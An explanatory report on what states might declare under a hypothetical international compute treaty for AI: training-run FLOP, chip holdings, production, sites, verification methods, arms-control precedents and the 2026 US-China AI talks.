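# Choosing what states report under a compute treaty

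## Compute, treaties and national declarations

A compute treaty would be an agreement between states to limit or supervise large-scale AI development through the computing power it needs. No such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted texts for one and studied how governments could check compliance. Under almost any version, each state would have to report something about its computing power to the other parties or to an international body. That could be a list of its large training projects, a count of its chips, or only a statement that it has stayed below an agreed limit. The choice matters because a figure that reassures other governments also reveals something about the reporting state's strength in AI.

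"Compute" is the computing power that trains or runs AI systems. Treaty drafters focus on it largely because it takes physical form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty on this basis. In its notes on the draft, published on the site If Anyone Builds It, MIRI argues that the largest AI facilities are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw.

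### Chips, operations and speed

AI developers run their computations on AI chips, processors that perform many multiplications and additions at once. The usual reference chip is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Operators install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, which provide the electricity, cooling and fast internal networks the chips need.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numerical values until its outputs improve. In inference, the developer or its customers run the finished model to get answers, software or images. The same chips can do either job, so a count of chips is not enough to determine how their owner uses them.

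Two units describe the work. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic steps in a computation. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. One relates to the other as distance does to speed, and the difference has consequences in a treaty text: a limit of 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) caps the size of a training run, meaning the whole computation that produces a model, while a limit in FLOP/s caps the size of a computer. The link between them is a short formula:

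**operations = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves over the period. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data and for each other, and break down.

MIRI's notes estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP. The estimate assumes that the chips compute with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that allows higher speed, and that they run at 50% utilisation, which MIRI considers realistic but optimistic. An H100 has a top speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in this format, so sixteen of them at half speed deliver 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes 625,000 seconds, or about 7.2 days. The small difference from MIRI's figure comes from rounding the chip's speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger and would take the same chips about two years.

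MIRI uses this result to justify the cut-off in its draft, under which clusters of more than 16 H100s would be monitored. The calculation indicates that someone with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could reach the level at which the draft's training rules begin, but that reaching the prohibited level would be impractical.

The inputs are debatable. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 runs at roughly half the speed, so the same 10^22 FLOP would take about two weeks. Halving utilisation to 25% would also double the time. An inspector can count chips and look up their top speed, but utilisation depends on the software and the network, so someone has to measure it or assume a value.

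States also own different kinds of chips. To add them up, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. For example, 600,000 chips with half the speed of an H100 count as 300,000 H100-equivalents. The result depends on how analysts measure performance. Two chips with the same speed in FLOP/s can differ in memory or in how fast they exchange data, and the one with slower connections may be much worse at training a large model. A treaty that used H100-equivalents would have to specify the number format and the measure of performance, or parties could report quite different figures for the same hardware.

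### State A

State A is an imaginary country that does not represent any real one. It has 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, each assumed, as in MIRI's example, to deliver 10^15 FLOP/s in practice. Its total capacity is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP a day and 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100s in mid-2025 at around $500,000. At that price, State A's chips alone would have cost about $62 billion.

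The formula gives the time that clusters of various sizes would need for three sizes of training run:

| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 2,000,000 (all of State A) | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 14 hours |

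The bottom row is a theoretical limit, because State A's chips would be spread across many data centres and owners, and nobody could link them all into one machine at the same utilisation. The middle rows are more realistic. They also show that a sizeable project needs only a small part of a large country's holdings. 10,000 chips are 0.5% of State A's total, and they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under four months.

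### Declarations and their verification

In a declaration, a state reports on its compute to the other parties or to a treaty body. State A might declare that it hosts 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, or that no training run on its territory in the past quarter exceeded 10^25 FLOP. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use "declared" to mean self-reported. They would prefer states to report through technologies that keep the details confidential.

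One of State A's two statements concerns the compute it owns, which is a stock on a given date, and the other concerns the compute it uses, which is an amount of work over a period. Each quantity limits the other without determining it. State A's chips could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in a 90-day quarter, so its use could be anywhere from zero to that amount. A state that declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP within 90 days must have used at least 12,900 H100-equivalents, but it could have had any number more.

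Verifiers need information about both holdings and use to make the checks that Baker and colleagues describe. For declared uses, they have to confirm that a model and its outputs came from the computation the state described, and that the model, data and code have whatever properties the rules require. To detect undeclared uses, they have to account for all the working time of known data centres and confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Information about use is enough for the checks on declared uses. Accounting for working time requires comparing use with holdings, while searching for hidden sites requires only information about holdings.

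To illustrate the accounting step, suppose State A has the capacity for 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in a quarter and declares uses that total 1.0 × 10^28. Inspectors would want an explanation for the remaining 0.6 × 10^28. Idle chips might account for all of it, but so might sixty undeclared training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Ownership is also complicated to report because chips, their owners and their users may be in different countries. Companies can rent capacity in a foreign data centre without buying chips. In November 2026 the Trump administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to a Bloomberg report published by Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A state could declare the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own anywhere, or the chips its companies use, and get a different total each way. Unless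 the treaty specifies which to count, two states may both count the same data centre, or neither may count it. Ownership figures are also commercially and militarily sensitive, which affects how willing states will be to report them.

Verification is the separate work of finding out whether a declaration is true and complete. In a paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues argue that a state may be unwilling to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust that others are doing the same. They describe three technical sources of evidence, which are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. Three more sources rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think that each source could verify compliance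 on its own if states built it out fully, but that determined states could get round the technical ones until research has advanced considerably. States could start the personnel-based ones with little preparation, but it is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

Hidden chips are the hardest part, and smaller sites are harder to find. MIRI judges, in its notes on If Anyone Builds It, that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, that it is unclear how easy one with 1,000 would be, and that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI advocates a strict treaty, and its estimates are untested. If they are roughly right, sites of about 1,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, are at the edge of what other governments could find on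 their own.

A declaration has some value even where checking is weak, because it commits a government to a specific claim that an inspector, a defector or a satellite image may later contradict. Baker and colleagues also note that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate with checks as itself a violation, with nuclear non-proliferation as a partial precedent.

### US-China talks at the end of 2026

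Any compute treaty would need the United States and China, which make the most powerful AI models. Their governments have begun talks on a much narrower subject. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that Bessent did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the first dialogue on AI between the two sides and said they were held under the existing trade consultations, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

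Within days, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The Chinese government's account said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together to prevent its misuse. It also affirmed that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any enforcement or verification mechanism. She classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary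 steps that make rivals less opaque to each other.

It is hard to establish what the promised November exchange produced. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement would not oblige either state to report compute. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on a Taiwanese news site, dated the next round of the AI dialogue to 27 November, but no account of that session appears to be public. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI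 To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear.

According to the same article, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, urged the two sides to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report. So the governments have not yet agreed on what a report would cover even for incidents, which are less sensitive than chip holdings. Neither government shows much interest in limits on AI. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told the Hong Kong forum where Gong spoke that "development is paramount".

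Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation over AI risk, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve Chinese and Western authors. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that another party could check. A declaration that State A hosts 2,000,000 H100-equivalents is such a claim, whereas an inspector could not test a promise to develop AI responsibly in the same way. The paper discusses three complementary approaches to checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both governments would accept will take further research, testing and discussions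 with public authorities and industry.

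## The trade-off between assurance and exposure

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to hold the balance of power where it is, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle is what inspections reveal beyond compliance. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect. Every figure that a state reports under a compute treaty would pose the same problem of exposure.

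### The model

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that could arm and one that monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or proposes a settlement of their disputes. The arming state decides whether to admit monitoring and whether to accept the proposal. It can then invest in new weapons, and the investment succeeds with some probability. If the investment fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt. Cooperation from the arming state, through inspections or voluntary reports, makes detection more likely, but it can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

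A deal holds only if cheating does not pay. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k**

Here λ is the chance that one period's effort succeeds, τ is the chance that monitoring detects a failed effort, G is the cheat's gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding arms spending and conflict, and it is the most the cheat can lose. The left side includes both successful and detected cheating, because new weapons soon become known and end the deal.

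To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose a weapons effort costs 1 unit, has a one-in-twenty chance of success and would gain the cheat 100 units if it succeeded, while the deal is worth 10. Cheating then has an expected profit of 4 units, so deterring it requires at least a 40% chance that the cheat loses the deal. Success would also end the deal, which accounts for 5 percentage points, so monitoring has to catch about 37% of failed efforts to make up the other 35. If success would gain the cheat 200 units, monitoring has to catch about 89%.

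Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. A second condition, the security requirement, sets a maximum. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal, and the arming state will refuse monitoring. A deal is possible only when the minimum lies below the maximum. Where openness reveals nothing militarily useful, the model predicts a deal no matter how strong the temptation to cheat, and detection never has to be perfect. Reporting that exposes less could therefore make a compute treaty possible even without better detection.

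Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms. They expect a modest number to make little difference, but a high rate would undermine a deal because compliant states would risk punishment too. This is a concern for compute because inspectors may have to estimate utilisation, and a wrong estimate could make a compliant state look like a violator.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

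After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. He had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt. Iraq's case suggests that a compute treaty which treated refusal to cooperate as a violation would also find innocent states in violation if inspectors asked for more than they needed to verify the treaty's limits.

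Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors on the ground could have checked them. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and might then have stopped believing in it. The sensitive information was a quantity, and Britain feared an ally's reaction as well as an enemy's.

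The superpowers reached agreement when they could monitor each other from outside or when they found a less revealing form of inspection. Talks on a freeze of nuclear forces failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellite surveillance had improved. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. In the second round of talks, it proposed placing inspectors at a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides knew that some violations could go undetected. The sensor is a close precedent for a yes-or-no declaration about compute.

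Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries. They chose the settings for variety, so the cases show that the trade-off can block agreements in very different circumstances, but not how often it does. The evidence about Soviet reasoning is also thinner than that from American and British archives.

### Technologies with civilian and military uses

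Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest that some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 weapon technologies to find out why. They rated each on distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use) and integration (how widely armed forces and the civilian economy rely on it). Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and when integration is high they can learn about many things besides what they came to check.

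| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Few barriers to agreement, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Agreements possible with limited access, as with aircraft and naval vessels |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Agreements possible with intensive inspection, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" where almost no agreements emerged, as with drones and cyber weapons |

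AI chips are much like the technologies in the dead zone. The same data centre can serve banks, laboratories and an army, and a chip looks the same whichever customer is using it. However, where chips fall depends partly on what the treaty restricts. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to distinguish between customers, while a cap on the number of chips would not. Integration would still be a problem under a cap, because inspectors counting chips inside a data centre might learn about its other work. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate.

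### Applying the trade-off to AI

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information the check reveals, and what intelligence agencies can find out anyway. If those agencies already know everything a check would expose, the inspected state loses nothing by allowing it. A declaration should therefore be judged by how much it adds to what a rival already knows. Harack and colleagues expect workable compromises for most of the agreements they studied, but those that regulate AI development and use would first need a year or more of serious preparation.

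Daley (2026) is less optimistic in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, utilisation records and network traffic, which would also show how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are. Daley warns that summary figures also reveal sensitive information. A series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage patterns could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and hiring data, or store them to analyse later with better tools.

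Coe and Vaynman expect better sensing to make arms control easier, because states can then check more from outside. Daley points out that the same improvements help a rival extract secrets from whatever a state discloses. He describes a loop in which states share less because they fear this, uncertainty grows, and domestic opponents of the treaty use the uncertainty to demand more access. He does not measure how strong this effect is. As a remedy, he proposes "filterability", a design that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitor kept. He says that whether this could work for advanced AI against a hostile state is conjecture.

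### Are chip holdings less sensitive than chip use?

Baker and colleagues argue that declaring who owns compute is less sensitive than declaring how they use it. In their scheme, declarations of use would include model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), training data and code, all of which a competitor could exploit directly. The location of a data centre is less useful to a competitor. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger.

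Harack and colleagues see more risk in disclosing where chips are. If a military regards AI chips as crucial to its power, they argue, it will not want a rival to know where all of them are. The information could also help with a cyberattack in peacetime. They think location matters much less for businesses. They also describe hardware that would let a monitor check chips without being able to locate them accurately.

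The Cold War precedent supports Baker and colleagues only in part. By the 1970s satellites could find fixed missile silos, so exchanging their locations revealed little. Both sides also kept missiles on submarines, whose positions they did not share. The closest equivalent to a silo in AI is a very large commercial data centre, which other governments can probably find. A small military cluster is more like a submarine. States can also stop sharing when relations worsen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reported during the Biden administration that Washington had halted notifications to Russia on the locations of missiles and launchers. Unlike mobile launchers, data centres cannot move after their owners stop reporting them.

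The precedent also concerns locations, which a national total does not include. Britain's worry about its depleted stocks is a better comparison, and it shows that a government may want to hide a number even when that number would not help anyone aim a weapon. A state that has exaggerated its AI capacity would have the same reason to hide its chip count.

Whether declaring compute use reveals more than declaring chip ownership also depends on the level of detail. State A might declare only that no training run on its territory exceeded 10^25 FLOP last quarter. This declaration of use would contain no model weights or code, and it would reveal far less than a register of every chip and its address. Baker and colleagues are probably right about the detailed declarations they have in mind, but their ranking does not apply to short statements.

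### When disclosure steadies a rivalry

Disclosure can also benefit the state that discloses. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), strategic stability in its narrowest sense means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up their nuclear forces (arms race stability). Honest reporting could help with both if it corrected exaggerated fears. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation welcomed the Biden administration's publication of American nuclear data because it communicated predictability.

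The same argument applies to compute. Suppose a rival thinks State A might have 3,000,000 H100-equivalents and plans its own purchases to match. If State A credibly stated that it had no more than 2,500,000, the rival could buy 500,000 fewer chips, and State A could avoid having to respond. Daley similarly argues that reciprocal warning lets both sides continue development while making surprises less harmful.

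Coe and Vaynman answer this in their model by assuming that a state would publish any helpful information with or without a treaty, so monitoring adds only the harmful part. That assumption holds where rivals can check the published figure themselves. It is less convincing for chips, because a rival has little reason to believe a reassuring number that nobody has verified. A treaty could make that number credible.

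Acton (2012) argues in *Transparency and Strategic Stability* that transparency about nuclear forces could, in some circumstances, cause an arms build-up or raise the probability of nuclear use. A compute declaration could also cause a build-up by showing a rival that it is further behind than it thought. Daley adds that a country expecting a permanent advantage from its lead has little reason to give warning. So whether a declaration reassures a rival depends on what the rival believed beforehand and which way the declared figure changes that belief.

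### A procedure for minimum disclosure

These arguments suggest a way to design a declaration that meets the transparency requirement while exposing as little as possible. The example below assumes a treaty that caps each state at 2,500,000 H100-equivalents.

1. Write the treaty rule as a yes-or-no claim. For State A, the claim is that it hosts no more than 2,500,000 H100-equivalents on the reporting date. If drafters cannot write such a claim, the rule is too vague for any declaration to settle.

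2. Find the quantity that decides the claim. Here it is the number of H100-equivalents on State A's territory. The owners of the chips, their customers and the models they train make no difference to the answer, so the declaration can leave them out.

3. Drop every digit that cannot change the answer. An exact count of 2,013,460 and a rounded figure of 2,000,000 both show compliance, and so does the single word "below". Rounding must not carry a figure across the line, as it would if a state with 2,600,000 reported to the nearest 500,000.

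4. Estimate what a rival would learn. The comparison is with what the rival could work out without the declaration, including anything it could infer by combining the declaration with other sources.

5. Test how a cheat would exploit the omission. Suppose State A hides 600,000 chips, which puts it over the cap, and still declares "below". A rival's intelligence service then finds one hidden site with 50,000 chips. State A can reply that it had included them, and inspectors would have to count the chips everywhere to prove otherwise. If State A had also filed a list of its sites, the missing entry would be evidence in itself.

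After a failure at the fifth step, the drafters have to add something back, starting with the least revealing addition that closes the gap. In the example, they could require the list of sites but have State A file it with an international body that keeps it from other governments. Coe and Vaynman note that such a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust it, and an adversary could infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

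The fourth step needs a measure. Marginal disclosure is what a rival learns from a declaration beyond what it could already estimate, and it can be expressed in bits:

**marginal disclosure = log2(range before ÷ range after)**

The range before is the width of the interval in which the rival places the true figure without the declaration, and the range after is the width of that interval once the rival has read the declaration. Each bit halves the range. If the declaration doesn't narrow the rival's estimate, the ranges are equal and the result is zero.

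Suppose the treaty cap is 2,500,000 H100-equivalents and a rival estimates that State A has between 1,000,000 and 3,000,000. If State A declares only that it is below the cap, the rival's range shrinks from 2,000,000 to 1,500,000, disclosing 0.4 bits. If State A instead reports its total to the nearest 1,000, the range shrinks to 1,000, disclosing 11 bits. Either declaration settles whether State A is under the cap. If the rival already knew that State A was below the cap, the first declaration would disclose nothing.

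An unexpected answer discloses more than an expected one. If State A had said it was above the threshold, the rival would have been left with a range of 500,000 chips, a disclosure of 2 bits. On average, though, a single yes-or-no answer cannot disclose more than one bit, whatever the rival believed beforehand. Baker and colleagues similarly observe that a test which returns only "pass" or "fail" gives a verifier little opportunity to extract secrets. Repeated questions weaken this protection. Eleven yes-or-no answers, each about a threshold halfway through the remaining range, would place State A's total within 1,000 chips.

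The formula treats every value in the rival's range as equally likely, and it does not work if the true figure lies outside that range. It also gives every bit the same weight. For Britain in the 1930s, a little information about empty stores could have done more damage than a detailed account of its battleships, which other governments could already count. Negotiators can use bits to compare two versions of the same declaration, but they must still judge how much harm each version would do.

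## Which quantities suit which treaty rules

It is easy to write a declaration for a cap on the chips a country hosts, because a chip count shows whether the country complies. Other rules need other figures. For example, a country's chip total would not show whether one of its companies had trained a model above a permitted size. Drafters have six main quantities to choose from: the operations in one training run, the operations performed over a period, installed chips, chips made and transferred, the sites that house the chips, and the electricity those sites draw. Each needs counting rules, because a loose definition would let a state report truthfully and still do what the treaty aims to prevent.

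### Operations in one training run

Drafters use the FLOP in a training run as a rough guide to the model's abilities. A treaty can use this figure to cap single runs or to require notice of large ones. A state can show that it has kept to a cap by reporting only its largest run. A full list would also show rivals how many projects the country has and how often its developers start new ones.

A FLOP count depends on the number format, because operations on shorter numbers take less work. One draft treaty for a global compute cap would ban models above 10^24 FLOP, and it defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. By converting operations in proportion to number length, a developer could perform 1.8 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers and declare 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit.

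*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's draft, which handles the problem better. The draft counts either the operations in the format the developer used or the equivalent number in 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by changing format. If the conversion is again proportional to bit length, 1.8 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers count in full, and 10^24 operations on 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10^24.

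Developers could also split a run into stages, training a model up to the limit, saving it, and continuing the next day under a new name. To prevent this, MIRI's draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, meaning any training that follows a model's first run. However, the limit applies to each run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training explains how to add up several runs on the same model. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report, so on a literal reading a developer could do twenty post-training runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP without reporting any of them, even though they total 1.8 × 10^23, well over the limit. Inspectors might treat them as a single run, but it would be safer for the treaty to count every operation that contributed to a model.

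Operators might instead report training as inference, since the same chips do both. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that power readings and other outside measurements could tell the two apart if a government tried to deceive inspectors. They see more promise in restricting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. Answering users' questions in text sends little data out of the group, whereas training one model across many groups requires them to exchange large updates constantly. Operators could restrict the links this way with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to any code.

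A notice rule has to apply before a run begins. In State A, 10,000 chips would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, so a quarterly report would arrive long after the model was trained. Under MIRI's draft, states would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, with an estimate of the total FLOP. A developer could give a low estimate and train past it, so inspectors would still need to check the chips and hours used.

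The advance report would also include all the training code and data. Scher and colleagues want these because the draft permits only approved training techniques in this range, and a count of operations could not show which techniques a developer used. Inspectors could examine the material on site but not take it away. The article requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before training starts, but its commentary describes reporting without approval, which would leave a developer under much less foreign control.

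### Operations over a period

The total FLOP that a country's chips perform in a quarter could be used to check compliance with a cap on total use. That total cannot be used to check a cap on single training runs, because it does not show how much of the work was training and how much was answering customers' questions.

Totals are more useful for one data centre at a time, where inspectors can account for the chips' working time, as Baker and colleagues propose. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting" and would have the operator show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Verifiers could confirm an entry in the operator's records by rerunning the computation in a facility that both sides trust. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which gives it 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours, so the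 operator has to account for at least 87% of the total to rule one out. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, it has to account for 99.9%, so its records can have almost no gaps.

Chip-hours are harder to manipulate than FLOP. If an operator claims its chips ran at 40% of top speed when they ran at 50%, the FLOP figure omits a fifth of the work, but the chip-hours stay the same. Inspectors would still have to assume a speed to work out how large a run could fit in any missing chip-hours, and the cautious choice is the highest speed the chips could reach in practice.

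A rival could infer from a jump in either figure that a large project had started. Daley warns about this kind of leak in summary figures.

### Installed chips

The stock of installed chips measures capacity, so it suits a cap on national holdings. The cap needs to be set in H100-equivalents because a limit on the number of chips would encourage states to buy faster ones. If State A replaced a quarter of its chips with models three times as fast, it would still have 2,000,000 chips, but its capacity would rise from 2,000,000 to 3,000,000 H100-equivalents.

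MIRI's draft defines an H100-equivalent as either 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or a "total processing performance" of 15,840, which is the speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The two measures agree for the H100, since 990 × 16 = 15,840, but they can differ for other chips. For example, a chip designed for 8-bit work might perform 495 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. It would count as half an H100 on the first measure and a whole one on the second, calculated at 8 bits. A state with 400,000 of these chips could declare 200,000 H100-equivalents and cite the treaty in its defence. Requiring the higher result, as the draft does for training runs, would prevent this.

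Drafters also have to decide which chips to leave out. Under MIRI's draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction. Without this rule, a state could report chips as broken or surplus and keep using them. Clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer stay off the register, which spares individuals and small firms from registering but leaves an unknown number of chips uncounted.

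A chip total is difficult to check on its own, but much easier if the state also reports each chip's serial number. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 20,000 of State A's 2,000,000 listed chips had left their declared sites, inspectors would need to check only 230 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. This method cannot detect undeclared chips, because inspectors can pick only from the serial numbers on the state's list.

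### Chips made and transferred

Production and trade figures measure how fast capacity is growing. They are related to the stock by a simple balance:

**closing stock = opening stock + made + received − sent abroad − destroyed**

Suppose State A starts the year with 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, makes 100,000, imports 300,000, exports 50,000 and destroys 50,000. It should end the year with 2,300,000. If it declares 2,200,000, inspectors will ask about the other 100,000.

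The same figures are enough to judge compliance with a freeze on growth, without a national total. State A would comply if it added no more capacity than it exported or destroyed, whether it had 1,000,000 or 3,000,000 chips. So a government that wanted to hide its total might find a freeze easier to accept than a cap. It would still disclose its manufacturing output and its reliance on foreign suppliers, and both could help a rival plan export controls.

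Chip production is unusually easy to monitor because so few companies take part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of printing machines. Baker adds that instruments on the machines, records of material purchases and checks at the factory gates could reveal unreported output.

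Importers and exporters both know about a sale, so their reports can be compared. If the register did not require buyers to confirm each transfer, a company could invent a buyer and keep the chips. The register should also include rentals if the treaty tracks who uses chips as well as who owns them. States could still get round these records by smuggling chips or by making older types that the rules do not cover.

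Chips that companies sold before the treaty began are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Production records would therefore be a good guide to growth after the treaty starts but a poor guide to the opening stock.

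### Sites

A list of sites and their locations shows how a country's capacity is spread out. It can settle whether a country has broken a ban on undeclared clusters, because a large cluster at an unlisted address is a violation whatever its chips are doing. The list also discloses addresses, which matters most for military sites that rivals have not already found.

The main loophole is the minimum size for registration. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s off the register. Eight clusters of that size, with 128 chips in total, could complete a prohibited run of slightly over 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days if they could work together without losing speed. The chips would cost about $4 million at mid-2025 prices. Slow connections would make the real run longer, though Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let separate data centres work increasingly as one. They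 also expect a treaty to encourage distributed training. Without limits, developers would put large runs in a few large data centres, while a government breaking a ban would try to spread the work out.

Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by treating chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links that carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same task. Their draft also forbids states from breaking up clusters to avoid the register. These rules are clear enough, but inspectors would have to find the small clusters to enforce them.

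Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites become hard to find below about 10,000 chips. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. They cite a program for analysing satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The sample was small, and they acknowledge that their estimate rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but sites that owners deliberately hide would be harder to find.

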